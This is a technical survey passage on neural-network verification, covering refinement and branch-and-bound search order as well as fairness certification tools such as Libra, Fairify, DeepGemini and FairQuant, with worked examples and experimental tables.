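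Splitting the first neuron would also prove it, but would create two pieces. DeepSRGR keeps one region and shrinks it, much as *Clip-and-Verify* later shrank boxes with the linear bound alone. In this example, clipping would give the same ranges. DeepSRGR's linear programs can also tighten the ranges of hidden neurons directly, but they take much longer than clipping.

On four networks for handwritten digits, Yang and colleagues tested 50 images each at radii that DeepPoly found difficult:

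| Hidden layers × neurons | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Average time for DeepSRGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 14 | 35 | 781 s |
| 6 × 100 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s |
| 6 × 200 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s |

One image took more than 17 hours. The tool stopped after five rounds of refinement for each spurious region. Raising the limit to 20 rounds proved two of the 15 images left unproved on the smallest network, and raising it to 50 proved no others. The method is incomplete because shrinking can stall before it eliminates the region. It also cannot confirm a real counterexample, so a failure always means "unknown".

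Every misclassified input must lie in one of the boxes that remain after a failed proof, so their total volume gives an upper bound on the share of the original region where the network can be wrong. Yang and colleagues computed this bound for ACAS Xu networks after dividing each region into 32 parts. In more than 75% of cases, DeepSRGR's upper bound was less than a tenth of the one from DeepPoly alone.

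### Which piece to examine next

The rules described so far decide how to split a piece. A verifier also has to decide which unfinished piece to examine next. The simplest order is breadth-first, which finishes each level of the tree of splits before going deeper. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, instead begin with the pieces most likely to contain a counterexample. Their tool, ABONN, gives each undecided piece the score

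λ · d/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where d is the number of splits that led to the piece, K is the number of neurons in the network, p is the lower bound on the margin and p_min is the most negative such bound. A piece that the verifier has proved scores −∞, and one with a real counterexample scores +∞.

A strongly negative bound suggests that the real margin may also be negative. Depth counts because every split removes some of the approximation, so if the bound is still negative after many splits, a loose approximation is a less likely explanation. With the default λ = 0.5, however, depth has little influence on a large network. If K is 6,244, one more split adds only 0.00008 to the score, so the order depends almost entirely on the bound. The order does not depend on the location of the spurious counterexample.

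In one small example, the whole problem has a bound of −2.7, and the first split produces pieces with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65. Breadth-first search splits the first piece and then the second, where it finds a real counterexample. ABONN splits the −2.65 piece first, which saves two of the seven bound calculations.

Always following the highest score can trap the search in an unproductive part of the tree, so ABONN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which adds a bonus for branches it has explored little. Oliva, from *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, has two versions that use the same score. One always chooses the highest-scoring branch. The other, based on simulated annealing, sometimes chooses a branch at random, with a probability that falls as the search goes on. If two branches differ by 0.1 in score, this probability is about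 90% at the start and 13% after 300 rounds.

### Speedups and their limits

Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 robustness problems and reported speedups over breadth-first search of up to 15.2 times on handwritten digits and 24.7 times on CIFAR-10. Oliva's largest speedups, on 690 problems, were 25 and 80 times, but the median for each version was only 2.2 times. The table shows how many problems each search order solved within 1,000 seconds.

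| Network | Problems | Breadth-first | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing | Median speedup, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 1.04 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 | 2.95 |

The order made almost no difference on the digits, though in the worst case greedy Oliva was 50 times slower than breadth-first search. On the photographs, greedy Oliva solved two to four times as many problems. Both tools also solved more of these problems than α,β-CROWN, but the description of the test machine lists an eight-core processor and no graphics processor, which α,β-CROWN needs to bound large batches quickly. Neither study tests breadth-first search preceded by a gradient attack like Charon's, which might find many of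 the same counterexamples sooner.

The gains came mainly from problems that had a counterexample. One counterexample disproves the property, so the verifier can skip the remaining pieces once it finds one. Suppose breadth-first search would have to examine 1,000 pieces, and only one reveals a violation. If that piece's position is random, the search examines about 500 pieces on average before finding it, while a good order might need only a handful.

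If the property holds, the verifier has to prove every final piece. The number of pieces depends on the bounds and the splitting rule. If both depend only on the piece being examined, the verifier builds the same tree and examines the same 1,000 pieces, whatever order it uses. Accordingly, Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search on the properties it proved.

ABONN was unexpectedly faster on some true properties of the CIFAR-10 Deep network. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the order in which it visits pieces led the splitting rule to choose better neurons. But in their algorithm the rule chooses a neuron based only on the current piece, so the order should not affect its choice, and they leave the question for future work. Order could shorten a proof in a verifier that reuses information from one piece on others, since an early result might then save work later.

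Order also matters if the verifier runs out of time before it completes a proof. If every finished piece is safe, the smallest bound among the unfinished pieces is a valid lower bound on the margin for the whole region. The verifier can raise this bound only by working on the piece it comes from, which is also where ABONN and Oliva tend to look for a counterexample.

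## Fairness checks on regions fixed in advance: Libra and Fairify

The verifiers Libra and Fairify check fairness over the whole input space by dividing it into pieces and looking for discriminatory pairs in each one. They became the baselines for later tools that use counterexamples. Kim and colleagues report that DeepGemini outperforms Libra and that their own tool, FairQuant, outperforms Fairify.

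*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Libra, which checks the fairness of networks that classify tabular data, such as loan applications. An earlier verifier, which gave definite guarantees for other fairness criteria, had scaled only to networks with two hidden neurons. Libra's users choose which inputs to protect, including proxies. For example, a credit model that never receives an applicant's race can still discriminate through the ZIP code, so a user may want to protect the ZIP code.

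### Working backwards from each decision

In principle, a fairness check needs no partition. The verifier can work backwards through the layers from each decision to find all the inputs that lead to it. It then drops the protected attribute from these sets of inputs and checks whether the sets for different decisions overlap. Any combination of attributes in the overlap describes two possible people who differ only in the protected attribute but receive different decisions.

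Suppose score s and experience e in the hiring network can take any real value in their ranges. The network rejects a woman if e ≥ 3.75s and a man if e ≥ 3.75(s − 1). It therefore rejects at least one gender wherever e ≥ 3.75(s − 1) and hires at least one gender wherever e < 3.75s. These regions overlap in a strip covering 15.6% of the input space, where the network hires women and rejects men. It is fair on the remaining 84.4%.

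On larger networks this takes too long, because every hidden neuron can double the number of cases. But many combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur, and within a small region most neurons may have a fixed state. Libra uses a quick forward pass to find such regions.

### How Libra divides the input space

The forward pass starts with the whole input space and bounds the neurons with a cheap method such as interval arithmetic. It treats each piece as follows:

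1. If the bounds allow only one decision, the piece is fair.
2. If at most U neurons are unstable, Libra keeps the piece for the backward analysis.
3. Otherwise, Libra halves the piece along an unprotected attribute. If that would make the attribute's interval shorter than a fraction L of its full range, Libra excludes the piece instead.

Libra never cuts along the protected attribute, because both members of a pair must stay in the same piece.

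Only h2 is unstable in the hiring network, so with U = 1 the whole input space goes to the backward analysis without being split. With U = 0 and L = 0.5, Libra can halve each unprotected attribute once. In the half with at least 2.5 years of experience, h2 is always active. In the quarter with less experience and scores of at least 3, interval arithmetic proves that everyone gets hired. In the last quarter, h2 remains unstable, so Libra excludes that quarter and covers 75% of the input space.

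An excluded piece can contain much of the discrimination. Urban and colleagues give the example of a small credit network whose inputs are the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to between 0 and 1. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, Libra excludes the quarter of the input space with the largest amounts. It finds discrimination by age for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, which make up 21% of the input space. Mazzucato and Urban (2021), in *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, raised U to 3 in the same example. Libra could then analyse the excluded quarter and found discrimination in almost all of it, which brought the total to 45.76%.

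After the forward pass, the original version of Libra groups the pieces by activation pattern, which lists the neurons that are always active and those that are always inactive. A piece with more fixed neurons can join a group with fewer if their patterns agree. Libra runs the backward analysis once for each group, considering both cases for every neuron that the pattern leaves open, and then tests each piece for an overlap. In practice, the result is exact for the pieces it analyses.

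Libra adapts its partition to the network by cutting only pieces that still have too many unstable neurons. According to Mazzucato and Urban, it chooses the attribute to cut at random and cuts its interval in half. Libra finishes the partition before the backward analysis looks for a discriminatory pair, so no counterexample can influence a cut.

### Libra's coverage and running time

Urban and colleagues report that Libra can analyse networks with hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of hidden neurons. Its coverage of the input space depends on the network and the two limits. Mazzucato and Urban measured this coverage on five small networks trained on the Adult dataset, US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated gender as the protected attribute and set L = 0.5 and U = 5. The table compares interval arithmetic with a combination of three methods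 that use linear bounds and exchange their results.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Intervals: coverage | Time | Combined bounds: coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 96.81% | 6 min 32 s | 99.44% | 4 min 40 s |
| 4 × 3 | 69.10% | 4 min 53 s | 77.29% | 2 min 30 s |
| 4 × 5 | 41.01% | 4 min 8 s | 68.23% | 8 min 9 s |
| 4 × 10 | 0.35% | 1 min 3 s | 51.18% | 38 min 27 s |
| 9 × 5 | 1.74% | 50 s | 55.53% | 6 min 22 s |

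With tighter bounds, the analysis covered more of every network's input space. On the two smallest networks, tighter bounds also saved time because the forward pass left fewer pieces for the much slower backward analysis.

On the network with 20 hidden neurons, allowing smaller pieces helped more than allowing more unstable neurons. Starting from L = 0.5 and U = 3, raising U to 5 increased coverage from 59% to 68% and took about eight minutes. Halving L to 0.25 instead increased coverage to 87% in about seven minutes.

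Mazzucato and Urban achieved full coverage of this network by having Libra relax the limits gradually, from L = 1 and U = 0 to L = 1/64 and U = 6. The run took 6 hours 43 minutes on four processors and certified about 95% of the input space as fair. A run that started with the final limits had not finished after six days, presumably because Libra accepted large pieces with up to six unstable neurons from the beginning.

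The 95% figure is an estimate, because Libra measures each discriminatory region by the size of a box around it. In the hiring network, a single box around the slanting strip would cover 33.3% of the input space, more than twice the strip's true share.

### How Fairify checks a piece

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a simpler partition. The user sets a maximum size, and Fairify cuts any attribute range larger than that into intervals of that size. Each combination of intervals, one per attribute, forms a piece. The cuts do not depend on the network's weights or on the results for other pieces.

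For each piece, Fairify asks the SMT solver Z3 for a discriminatory pair. The query contains two copies of the network, one for each member of the pair, and requires their outputs y and y′ to satisfy

(y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0).

Both inequalities are strict, so in the hiring network the query would miss the pair in which the man's output is exactly 0.

Fairify first shrinks the network for each piece. It uses interval arithmetic to find neurons that are inactive throughout the piece and removes them, which does not change the network's decisions there. For each remaining neuron that might be inactive, it then uses the solver to check whether the bounds on the previous layer allow a positive input. Biswas and Rajan expect this second step to find more inactive neurons. But interval arithmetic is already exact for a single weighted sum of independent intervals, so the step as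 they describe it should find nothing new.

If the solver does not finish within 100 seconds, Fairify also removes neurons that appear inactive on 1,000 simulated inputs and tries again. These neurons might be active on other inputs, so the result is guaranteed only for the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the reduced network in place of the original, and measured no loss of accuracy.

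The solver's answer has a different meaning for a piece and for the whole network:

| Answer | For one piece | For the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | The piece contains at least one discriminatory pair | At least one piece is SAT |
| UNSAT | The piece contains no discriminatory pair | Every piece is UNSAT |
| UNKNOWN | The solver ran out of time | No piece is SAT, and at least one is unsettled |

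### Results on 25 networks

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks, 16 of them from the data science site Kaggle. The networks predict whether a bank's client will subscribe to a term deposit (BM), whether a borrower is a good credit risk (GC), or whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (AC). Given 30 hours for each, Z3 alone settled only one network, and partitioning without pruning did no better.

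With 30 minutes per network, Fairify found discrimination (SAT) in 19 networks and left six unknown. These are the results that Zhang and Sun cite. With smaller pieces and twice the time, Fairify also found discrimination in three of the six unknown networks. The table shows six of the networks in the 30-minute test.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Pieces | SAT | UNSAT | UNKNOWN | UNSAT share of all pieces |
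|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 | 18 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 69.4% |
| BM4 | 300 | 510 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 5.9% |
| GC4 | 10 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 99.0% |
| GC3 | 9 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 3.0% |
| AC9 | 12 | 16,000 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 2.1% |
| AC11 | 40 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0% |

On BM4, AC9 and AC11, Fairify ran out of time before it reached most of the pieces. It checks them in random order, so the finished ones can still be used to estimate the share of all pieces that are fair. On AC9 it settled every piece it tried, and 46% of those were UNSAT, meaning fair. The share among all 16,000 pieces is probably similar, although Fairify proved only 2.1% of the 16,000 fair.

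Fairify can also check stricter requirements, such as whether a network gives the same decision to people who differ in both race and marital status. It then does not cut the region along marital status, because a cut could put the two people being compared in different pieces. It found violations in 21 of the 25 networks with one set of such queries and in 22 with another.

### What one counterexample leaves unsettled

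Fairify stops working on a piece as soon as it finds one discriminatory pair, so a SAT result doesn't indicate how many of the other pairs in the piece are discriminatory.

The hiring network shows how much this can hide. The table divides its 30 pairs by limiting how many whole-number values each unprotected attribute can take within a piece. Unlike Fairify's query, the table counts an output of 0 as a rejection.

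| Values per attribute, at most | Pieces | SAT | UNSAT | Pairs certified fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 80% |

The network is the same in every row, and its true fairness score is 80%. With four pieces, the two SAT pieces contain 18 pairs, of which 12 are fair. The method reaches the true score only when every pair has its own piece, which amounts to checking all the pairs one by one. It also makes more cuts than necessary. With a single cut between scores 2 and 3, it would certify 60% using two pieces instead of nine.

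When Kim and colleagues reran Fairify on GC3 with age as the protected attribute, 194 of the 201 pieces were SAT, six were UNSAT and one was UNKNOWN. Only the six UNSAT pieces, 2.98% of the input space, were certified fair. In Biswas and Rajan's own run, with sex as the protected attribute, 195 pieces were SAT and six were UNSAT. They report 100% coverage because they count both SAT and UNSAT pieces as covered.

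The 194 counterexamples come from an input space of more than 435 trillion possible applicants. The partition divides this space into 201 pieces, and since 201 is 3 × 67, it can have split at most two of the 20 attributes. An average piece contains about two trillion applicants, so it is not surprising that almost every piece contains at least one discriminatory pair. Much of the space inside these pieces is fair, since FairQuant later certified 58.44% of the whole space. Further counterexamples would not help much, because each would settle only one more pair.

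Ranking networks by their share of UNSAT pieces can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose one network has a single discriminatory pair in each of the 201 pieces, and another discriminates against everyone in one piece and nobody elsewhere. Fairify would certify 0% of the input space for the first network and 99.5% for the second, even though the second treats trillions more applicants unfairly.

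### The case for a fixed partition

The pieces of a fixed partition are easy to analyze in parallel because none depends on another's result, but the work has to be evenly distributed. In the original Libra, a processor that received a large group had to test all its pieces one after another while other processors stood idle. Mazzucato and Urban stopped sharing the backward analysis within groups, which repeated some work but cut the backward analysis from about 22 minutes to five in one case. For full coverage of the network with 20 hidden neurons, using 32 processors instead of four made the whole analysis about five times faster, reducing the time from 6 hours 43 minutes to 1 hour 19 minutes.

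The pieces also help developers locate a problem. Biswas and Rajan cite a developer who wanted "a hundred examples" of a fairness failure to persuade colleagues to fix it. Fairify can supply one from each SAT piece, and the pieces are spread across the input space. On BM3, another of the bank networks, it found 27 SAT pieces and 108 UNSAT ones, so a developer could check the training data for gaps in those 27 and skip the others.

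The smaller the piece, the more precisely this locates the problem. One SAT piece for an Adult network covered people aged 80 to 89 who worked 51 to 60 hours a week, with similarly narrow limits on several other attributes. Fairify found two 89-year-olds there who differed only in race and received different predictions. A developer learns much less from a piece containing two trillion loan applicants. But making the pieces smaller quickly produces too many to check. The Adult partition already had 16,000 pieces, and Fairify never got through more than 741 of them in 30 minutes.

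## DeepGemini: splitting every region that holds a discriminatory pair

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts with the entire input space as one region and cuts a region only if a verifier cannot prove it fair. A fixed partition like Fairify's makes the pieces equally small everywhere, even where the network is fair. When DeepGemini finds a discriminatory pair, it cuts the region in two and examines both halves, whereas Fairify would record the pair and move on. The regions DeepGemini proves fair add up to a fairness score, which rises as the tool runs.

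### Joining the network to a copy of itself

DeepGemini turns each pair of people into a single input, so that an ordinary verifier can search for discriminatory pairs. It places an identical copy N′ beside the network N. The two networks share the unprotected inputs, but each has its own protected inputs. If N has n inputs, of which j are protected, and m outputs, the joined network has n + j inputs and 2m outputs.

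For the hiring network, the joined network has the inputs s, e, g and g′ and four hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2s + 1.2e + 0.5g)

h1′ = ReLU(2s + 1.2e + 0.5g′)

h2 = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.4e + 0.7g)

h2′ = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.4e + 0.7g′)

Each copy calculates its output from its own hidden neurons, as before. The input s = 1, e = 3, g = 0, g′ = 1 represents the woman and the man with score 1 and three years of experience. The hiring network is fair if the two copies make the same decision on every input. This property concerns a single run of the joined network, so an existing verifier can check it. A protected attribute with many values, such as age, needs no extra queries, because the verifier can give the copies any two ages.

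The construction comes from computer security, where it is called self-composition. A program does not leak a secret if changing the secret never changes what an outsider can observe, and checking this also requires comparing two runs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2011), in *Secure information flow by self-composition*, combine a program with a renamed copy of itself and check an ordinary property of the result. In the fairness version, the protected attribute replaces the secret and the decision replaces the observable output.

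*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) also joins two copies of a network to check fairness, but it gives each copy a complete set of inputs and limits how far the two sets may differ. With 20 attributes, one of them protected, this takes 40 inputs instead of DeepGemini's 21. The separate inputs let the verifier also check whether people with slightly different incomes receive the same decision.

Joining two copies of the network doubles the number of neurons, and the time for a complete check can grow exponentially with that number. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), the verifiers available in 2017 could not handle global robustness, which also compares pairs of inputs, but later ones could. The paper suggests that trained networks may use only part of the complexity their size allows.

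An ordinary verifier also doesn't use the fact that the copies have the same weights. In the hiring network, plain intervals put h1 in [2, 16] for women and [2.5, 16.5] for men, which allows a difference of up to 14.5, although the two values always differ by exactly 0.5. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* avoids this imprecision by bounding the difference between matching neurons directly. For a man, h2 is between 0 and 0.7 higher than for the corresponding woman, so his output is at most 0.6 lower or 0.1 higher than hers. The pair can be discriminatory only if her output is above −0.1 and no higher than 0.6. Seven of the 30 pairs meet this condition, and six of those are discriminatory.

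### Why the reduction works, and where it fails

Xie and colleagues state the reduction as a theorem. Let predᵢ mean that N's output for class i is strictly larger than all its other outputs, and let pred′ᵢ mean the same for N′. The theorem states that N is fair if and only if every input of the joined network satisfies

(pred₁ and pred′₁) or (pred₂ and pred′₂) or … or (predₘ and pred′ₘ).

Soundness holds because any two people who differ only in protected attributes correspond to an input of the joined network. If the condition holds for that input, both copies output the same class, so N treats the two people alike. Conversely, if N is fair, the copies can never output different classes, so any violation a verifier finds is a discriminatory pair.

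The second direction fails when outputs can tie. Suppose a network ignores gender and hires everyone whose score is above 2.5. If scores can take any real value, the outputs for "hire" and "reject" are equal at 2.5. Neither output is strictly larger, so the condition fails even though the network is fair. The same happens in any region where a network with real-valued inputs makes more than one decision, because its outputs must tie on the boundary between decisions. DeepGemini proved many networks fair in its experiments, so its actual queries probably exclude such ties.

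*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by comparing two people only if the network's confidence in at least one of the decisions is above a chosen threshold. A tie between two classes means a confidence of 50%, so a threshold of 50% excludes ties.

DeepGemini passes its queries to Marabou, which is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Marabou cannot directly express that two copies of a network choose different classes. Athavale and colleagues, who also use Marabou, run a separate query for each class to check whether the first copy can choose that class while the second does not. For a network with two classes and freely chosen protected inputs, one query should be enough, because swapping g and g′ turns one kind of violation into the other.

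Proving that a region is fair can take much longer than finding a discriminatory pair. Athavale and colleagues tested a network of at most 50 neurons trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend. At a confidence threshold of 99%, they took at most 26 seconds to find a pair that differed in ethnicity. At 99.9%, they took 171 minutes to prove that no such pair existed.

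### Counterexample-guided fairness analysis

A joined network alone gives only a yes or no. Kim and colleagues gave one to α,β-CROWN, which found discriminatory pairs in seconds and then stopped. To calculate a score, Xie and colleagues put the verifier inside a loop that they call counterexample-guided fairness analysis:

1. Build the joined network. Put the entire input space in a queue, and start with an empty list of fair regions and an empty set of discriminatory inputs.
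2. Take the region at the front of the queue.
3. Ask Marabou for a discriminatory pair in that region.
4. If Marabou proves that there is none, add the region to the list of fair regions.
5. If Marabou finds a pair, store it. Whether it finds one or returns "unknown", split the region and put the new regions at the back of the queue.
6. Calculate the score by dividing the total size of the fair regions by the size of the input space.
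7. Stop if the time has run out or the score is 1. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Because the queue is first in, first out, DeepGemini examines regions produced by fewer cuts first. It therefore finds large fair regions early, which matters when time is short. A region left after ten halvings adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the score but requires its own query.

Under the stopping rule, a run on a network with real-valued inputs and any discriminatory area always uses the whole time budget, because the score can never reach 1. With whole-number inputs, the queue can become empty before time runs out. The score is then exact, but the published loop doesn't test for an empty queue.

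Xie and colleagues' proof shows that the score is a lower bound on the true fairness score, although their lemma calls it "an approximation of the lower bound". Marabou has proved every region on the list fair, and the regions do not overlap, so their total size cannot exceed that of all fair inputs. DeepGemini counts any region it has not settled or reached as entirely unfair. The user can therefore stop the loop at any time and still have a valid lower bound.

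Like Libra, DeepGemini never cuts along a protected attribute. Cutting the hiring network's input space by gender would produce a false score of 100%.

The regions must also not share inputs. Xie and colleagues cut an interval [l, u] into [l, (l + u)/2] and [(l + u)/2, u], so both halves contain the midpoint. This makes no difference for real-valued attributes, because a shared edge has no area. But if interview scores are whole numbers, cutting [1, 5] this way puts score 3 in both halves and could count its six pairs twice, so the cut must assign score 3 to only one half.

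### Four splitting rules

The simplest of DeepGemini's four rules is to choose an unprotected attribute at random and cut its interval in half. The other three use different methods to choose the attribute.

The saliency-map rule uses a technique from adversarial attacks that ranks inputs by how effectively an attacker could use them to change the decision. It cuts the top-ranked attribute. The important-neuron rule selects the hidden neuron that contributes most to the decision and cuts the attribute to which this neuron responds most strongly. In the hiring network, h1 responds more to the interview score (weight 2) than to experience (1.2), while h2 responds more to experience (0.4) than to the score (−0.2). The rule therefore cuts the score if it selects h1 and experience if it selects h2.

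A rule that always splits the same attribute can prevent the fairness score from reaching its true value. Throughout the input space, the hiring network's output changes faster with each interview point than with each year of experience. A saliency rule that compared only these rates and ignored interval widths would always split the interview-score interval. With real-valued attributes, every resulting strip with interview scores below 2.33 contains discrimination at some level of experience. DeepGemini could then certify at most 66.7% of the input space, however long it ran, although 84.4% is fair. Xie and colleagues write that their lemma shows that the fairness score approaches its true value, but a lower bound alone does not guarantee this.

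The fourth rule, ε-greedy, combines two others, using one with probability ε and the other with probability 1 − ε. Xie and colleagues mainly combine the saliency-map or important-neuron rule with random choice, which ensures that every attribute eventually gets cut.

### The hiring network in 23 queries

Suppose DeepGemini cuts the interview score until each region contains only one score, and then cuts experience. When it cannot divide the values equally, the lower half gets the extra one. With whole-number inputs, the run looks like this:

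| Queries | Regions examined | Proved fair | Fairness score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everyone | none | 0% |
| 2–3 | s = 1–3; s = 4–5 | s = 4–5 | 40% |
| 4–5 | s = 1–2; s = 3 | s = 3 | 60% |
| 6–7 | s = 1; s = 2 | none | 60% |
| 8–11 | s = 1 with e = 0–2 and 3–5; s = 2 with e = 0–2 and 3–5 | s = 2, e = 0–2 | 70% |
| 12–17 | s = 1 with e = 0–1, 2, 3–4 and 5; s = 2 with e = 3–4 and 5 | s = 1, e = 5 | 73.3% |
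| 18–23 | s = 1 with e = 0, 1, 3 and 4; s = 2 with e = 3 and 4 | s = 1, e = 4; s = 2, e = 3 | 80% |

The score reaches its true value of 80% at query 22. Query 23 finds the last discriminatory pair and empties the queue, which shows that no fair pairs remain. The first five queries certify 60% of the input space, and the other 18 add only 20 percentage points.

DeepGemini makes five queries on applicants with score 1 and at most two years of experience. All three pairs there are discriminatory, so none of these queries can raise the fairness score. DeepGemini cannot record that a whole region is unfair, so it keeps cutting until it has isolated each pair. With real-valued attributes, it would keep cutting such a region until time ran out, and the number of pieces would double with each level of cuts.

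The order of the cuts greatly affects the number of queries. If DeepGemini cuts experience first, it needs 47 queries, more than it would take to check the 30 pairs one by one. Every level of experience from 0 to 5 includes exactly one discriminatory pair, so separating the levels certifies nobody. DeepGemini finds the first fair region only at query 11.

DeepGemini could also work out the answers to many queries in advance. When it splits a region containing a known discriminatory pair, that pair ends up in one of the halves, which therefore cannot be fair. This applies to 11 of the 23 queries in the table. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes VERAPAK, a robustness verifier that checks whether a region contains a stored counterexample before calling its verification engine on that region. If it does, VERAPAK immediately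 splits the region to isolate the counterexample. With the same check, DeepGemini would need only 12 calls to Marabou for the hiring network.

### How the loop differs from CEGAR

Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, describe DeepGemini as a form of CEGAR. But CEGAR refines only after a spurious counterexample, to correct an imprecise model. DeepGemini's counterexamples are all real, since Marabou checks the network itself, and DeepGemini splits the region after each one to separate fair inputs from unfair ones.

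The discriminatory pair that prompts a split remains in one of the halves, so the split cannot eliminate that counterexample the way a refinement in CEGAR does.

It is unclear whether the location of the pair affects the cut. A diagram of DeepGemini shows both the counterexample and the region going to the fairness analysis, and Xie and colleagues write that their rules take counterexamples into account. In the pseudocode, however, the splitting rule receives only the region. The random rule does not need the pair, and all the rules cut intervals in half. But a saliency map must measure the network's response at a specific input, and the discriminatory input would be a natural choice.

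If the pseudocode is accurate, the loop would calculate the same score with a verifier that returned only "fair" or "not proved", because the refinement uses only the fact that the proof failed. An "unknown" result can therefore lead to the same split. The discriminatory inputs are still useful to developers. The time limit keeps DeepGemini from splitting endlessly around a decision boundary, a problem Davis and colleagues warn about.

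### Experiments on German credit and COMPAS

Xie and colleagues tested DeepGemini on the German credit data, where the protected attribute was age, and on COMPAS, where it was race. They used two versions of each dataset, which Urban and colleagues had prepared for Libra. One is completely fair, and the other has a fairness score of 80%.

The first experiment tested the search for discriminatory pairs without the loop. It tested for age discrimination among people who own a house and race discrimination among women under 25. Xie and colleagues trained ten networks for each row of the table and each version of the data. The table gives the number of networks in which DeepGemini found a discriminatory pair and the average time per network.

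| Data, hidden layers × neurons | Trained on biased data | Time | Trained on fair data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, 4 × 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.42 s | 3 of 10 | 0.64 s |
| German, 4 × 20 | 9 of 10 | 0.34 s | 3 of 10 | 2.54 s |
| German, 4 × 30 | 10 of 10 | 1.23 s | 5 of 10 | 14.65 s |
| COMPAS, 4 × 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.91 s | 1 of 10 | 0.16 s |
| COMPAS, 4 × 20 | 10 of 10 | 37.0 s | 3 of 10 | 69.68 s |
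| COMPAS, 4 × 30 | 10 of 10 | 225.96 s | 2 of 10 | 213.34 s |

DeepGemini reached a verdict on all 120 networks. Of the 60 trained on fair data, 17 still discriminated. Tripling the number of neurons made the COMPAS queries more than a hundred times slower, at about 220 seconds each. Only eight such queries would fit within the loop's 1,800-second limit in the next experiments, though queries on smaller regions should be faster.

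To compare the splitting rules, Xie and colleagues ran the loop on networks with four hidden layers of 15 neurons, this time over the whole input space. They cite the rising scores as evidence that the refinement works, but the score cannot fall, because DeepGemini never removes a region from the fair list. No rule was best overall, and random splitting was among the best on the COMPAS networks trained on fair data. Choosing the attribute more carefully therefore brought no consistent benefit on these networks, even though the order of the cuts can double the number of queries in the hiring network. Xie and colleagues recommend trying the random rule first, because it has no parameters to tune, and then an ε-greedy mixture if the results are poor.

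In the last experiment, Xie and colleagues compared DeepGemini with Libra on larger COMPAS networks, training four networks of each size. The table gives the average fairness scores after at most 1,800 seconds. The two DeepGemini columns are for ε-greedy mixtures with random splitting.

| Hidden layers × neurons | DeepGemini, saliency map | DeepGemini, important neuron | Libra |
|---|---|---|---|
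| 5 × 10 | 48.41% | 48.09% | 0% |
| 5 × 15 | 69.89% | 70.02% | 50% |
| 5 × 20 | 58.2% | 50.07% | 21.58% |
| 5 × 30 | 30.91% | 35.83% | 0% |
| 5 × 50 | 50% | 29.17% | 0% |
| Average | 51.48% | 46.64% | 14.32% |

The paper gives Libra's average as 26.79% in the text, but the five values in its chart average 14.32%. DeepGemini's average of 51.48% matches the chart. DeepGemini scores higher at every size, so the discrepancy does not change the ranking.

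The size of the gap is less certain. With only four networks per size, one or two can change an average considerably. An average of 50%, for example, could come from two fully certified networks and two with no certified regions. Libra also ran with its default settings, which allowed up to four unstable neurons in a piece and cut each attribute's range to no less than a quarter. According to Xie and colleagues, it spent most of its time on the forward pass. The comparison also left out the tighter bounds that Mazzucato and Urban had added to Libra.

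## FairQuant: certified, falsified and undecided regions

FairQuant, which Kim and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, also starts with the whole input space as one region and splits it only where necessary. It bounds the network's outputs with symbolic interval analysis, which is much faster but less precise than computing an exact answer with Marabou. It can also record that a region is entirely unfair, so unlike DeepGemini, it doesn't have to isolate every discriminatory pair.

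### One pass for each group

For each region, FairQuant runs symbolic interval analysis twice, with the protected attribute fixed at a different value each time. In the hiring network, one pass covers the women in the region and the other covers the men. If the women's outputs lie in [L, U] and the men's in [L′, U′], there are five cases:

| Bounds | What the network does in the region | Result |
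|---|---|---|
| L > 0 and L′ > 0 | hires everyone | fair |
| U < 0 and U′ < 0 | rejects everyone | fair |
| L > 0 and U′ < 0 | hires every woman and rejects every man | unfair |
| U < 0 and L′ > 0 | rejects every woman and hires every man | unfair |
| anything else | not known | undecided |

"Unfair" means every pair in the region is discriminatory, whereas a SAT result from Fairify means only that at least one pair is. Both "fair" and "unfair" results are proven, because the bounds always contain the true outputs.

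Over the whole input space of the hiring network, the outputs for women lie in [−0.2, 2.64]. For men, the input of h2 lies in [−0.3, 2.5], so h2 is unstable for them too. Their outputs lie in [−0.8, 2.368]. Both output intervals contain 0, so the region is undecided.

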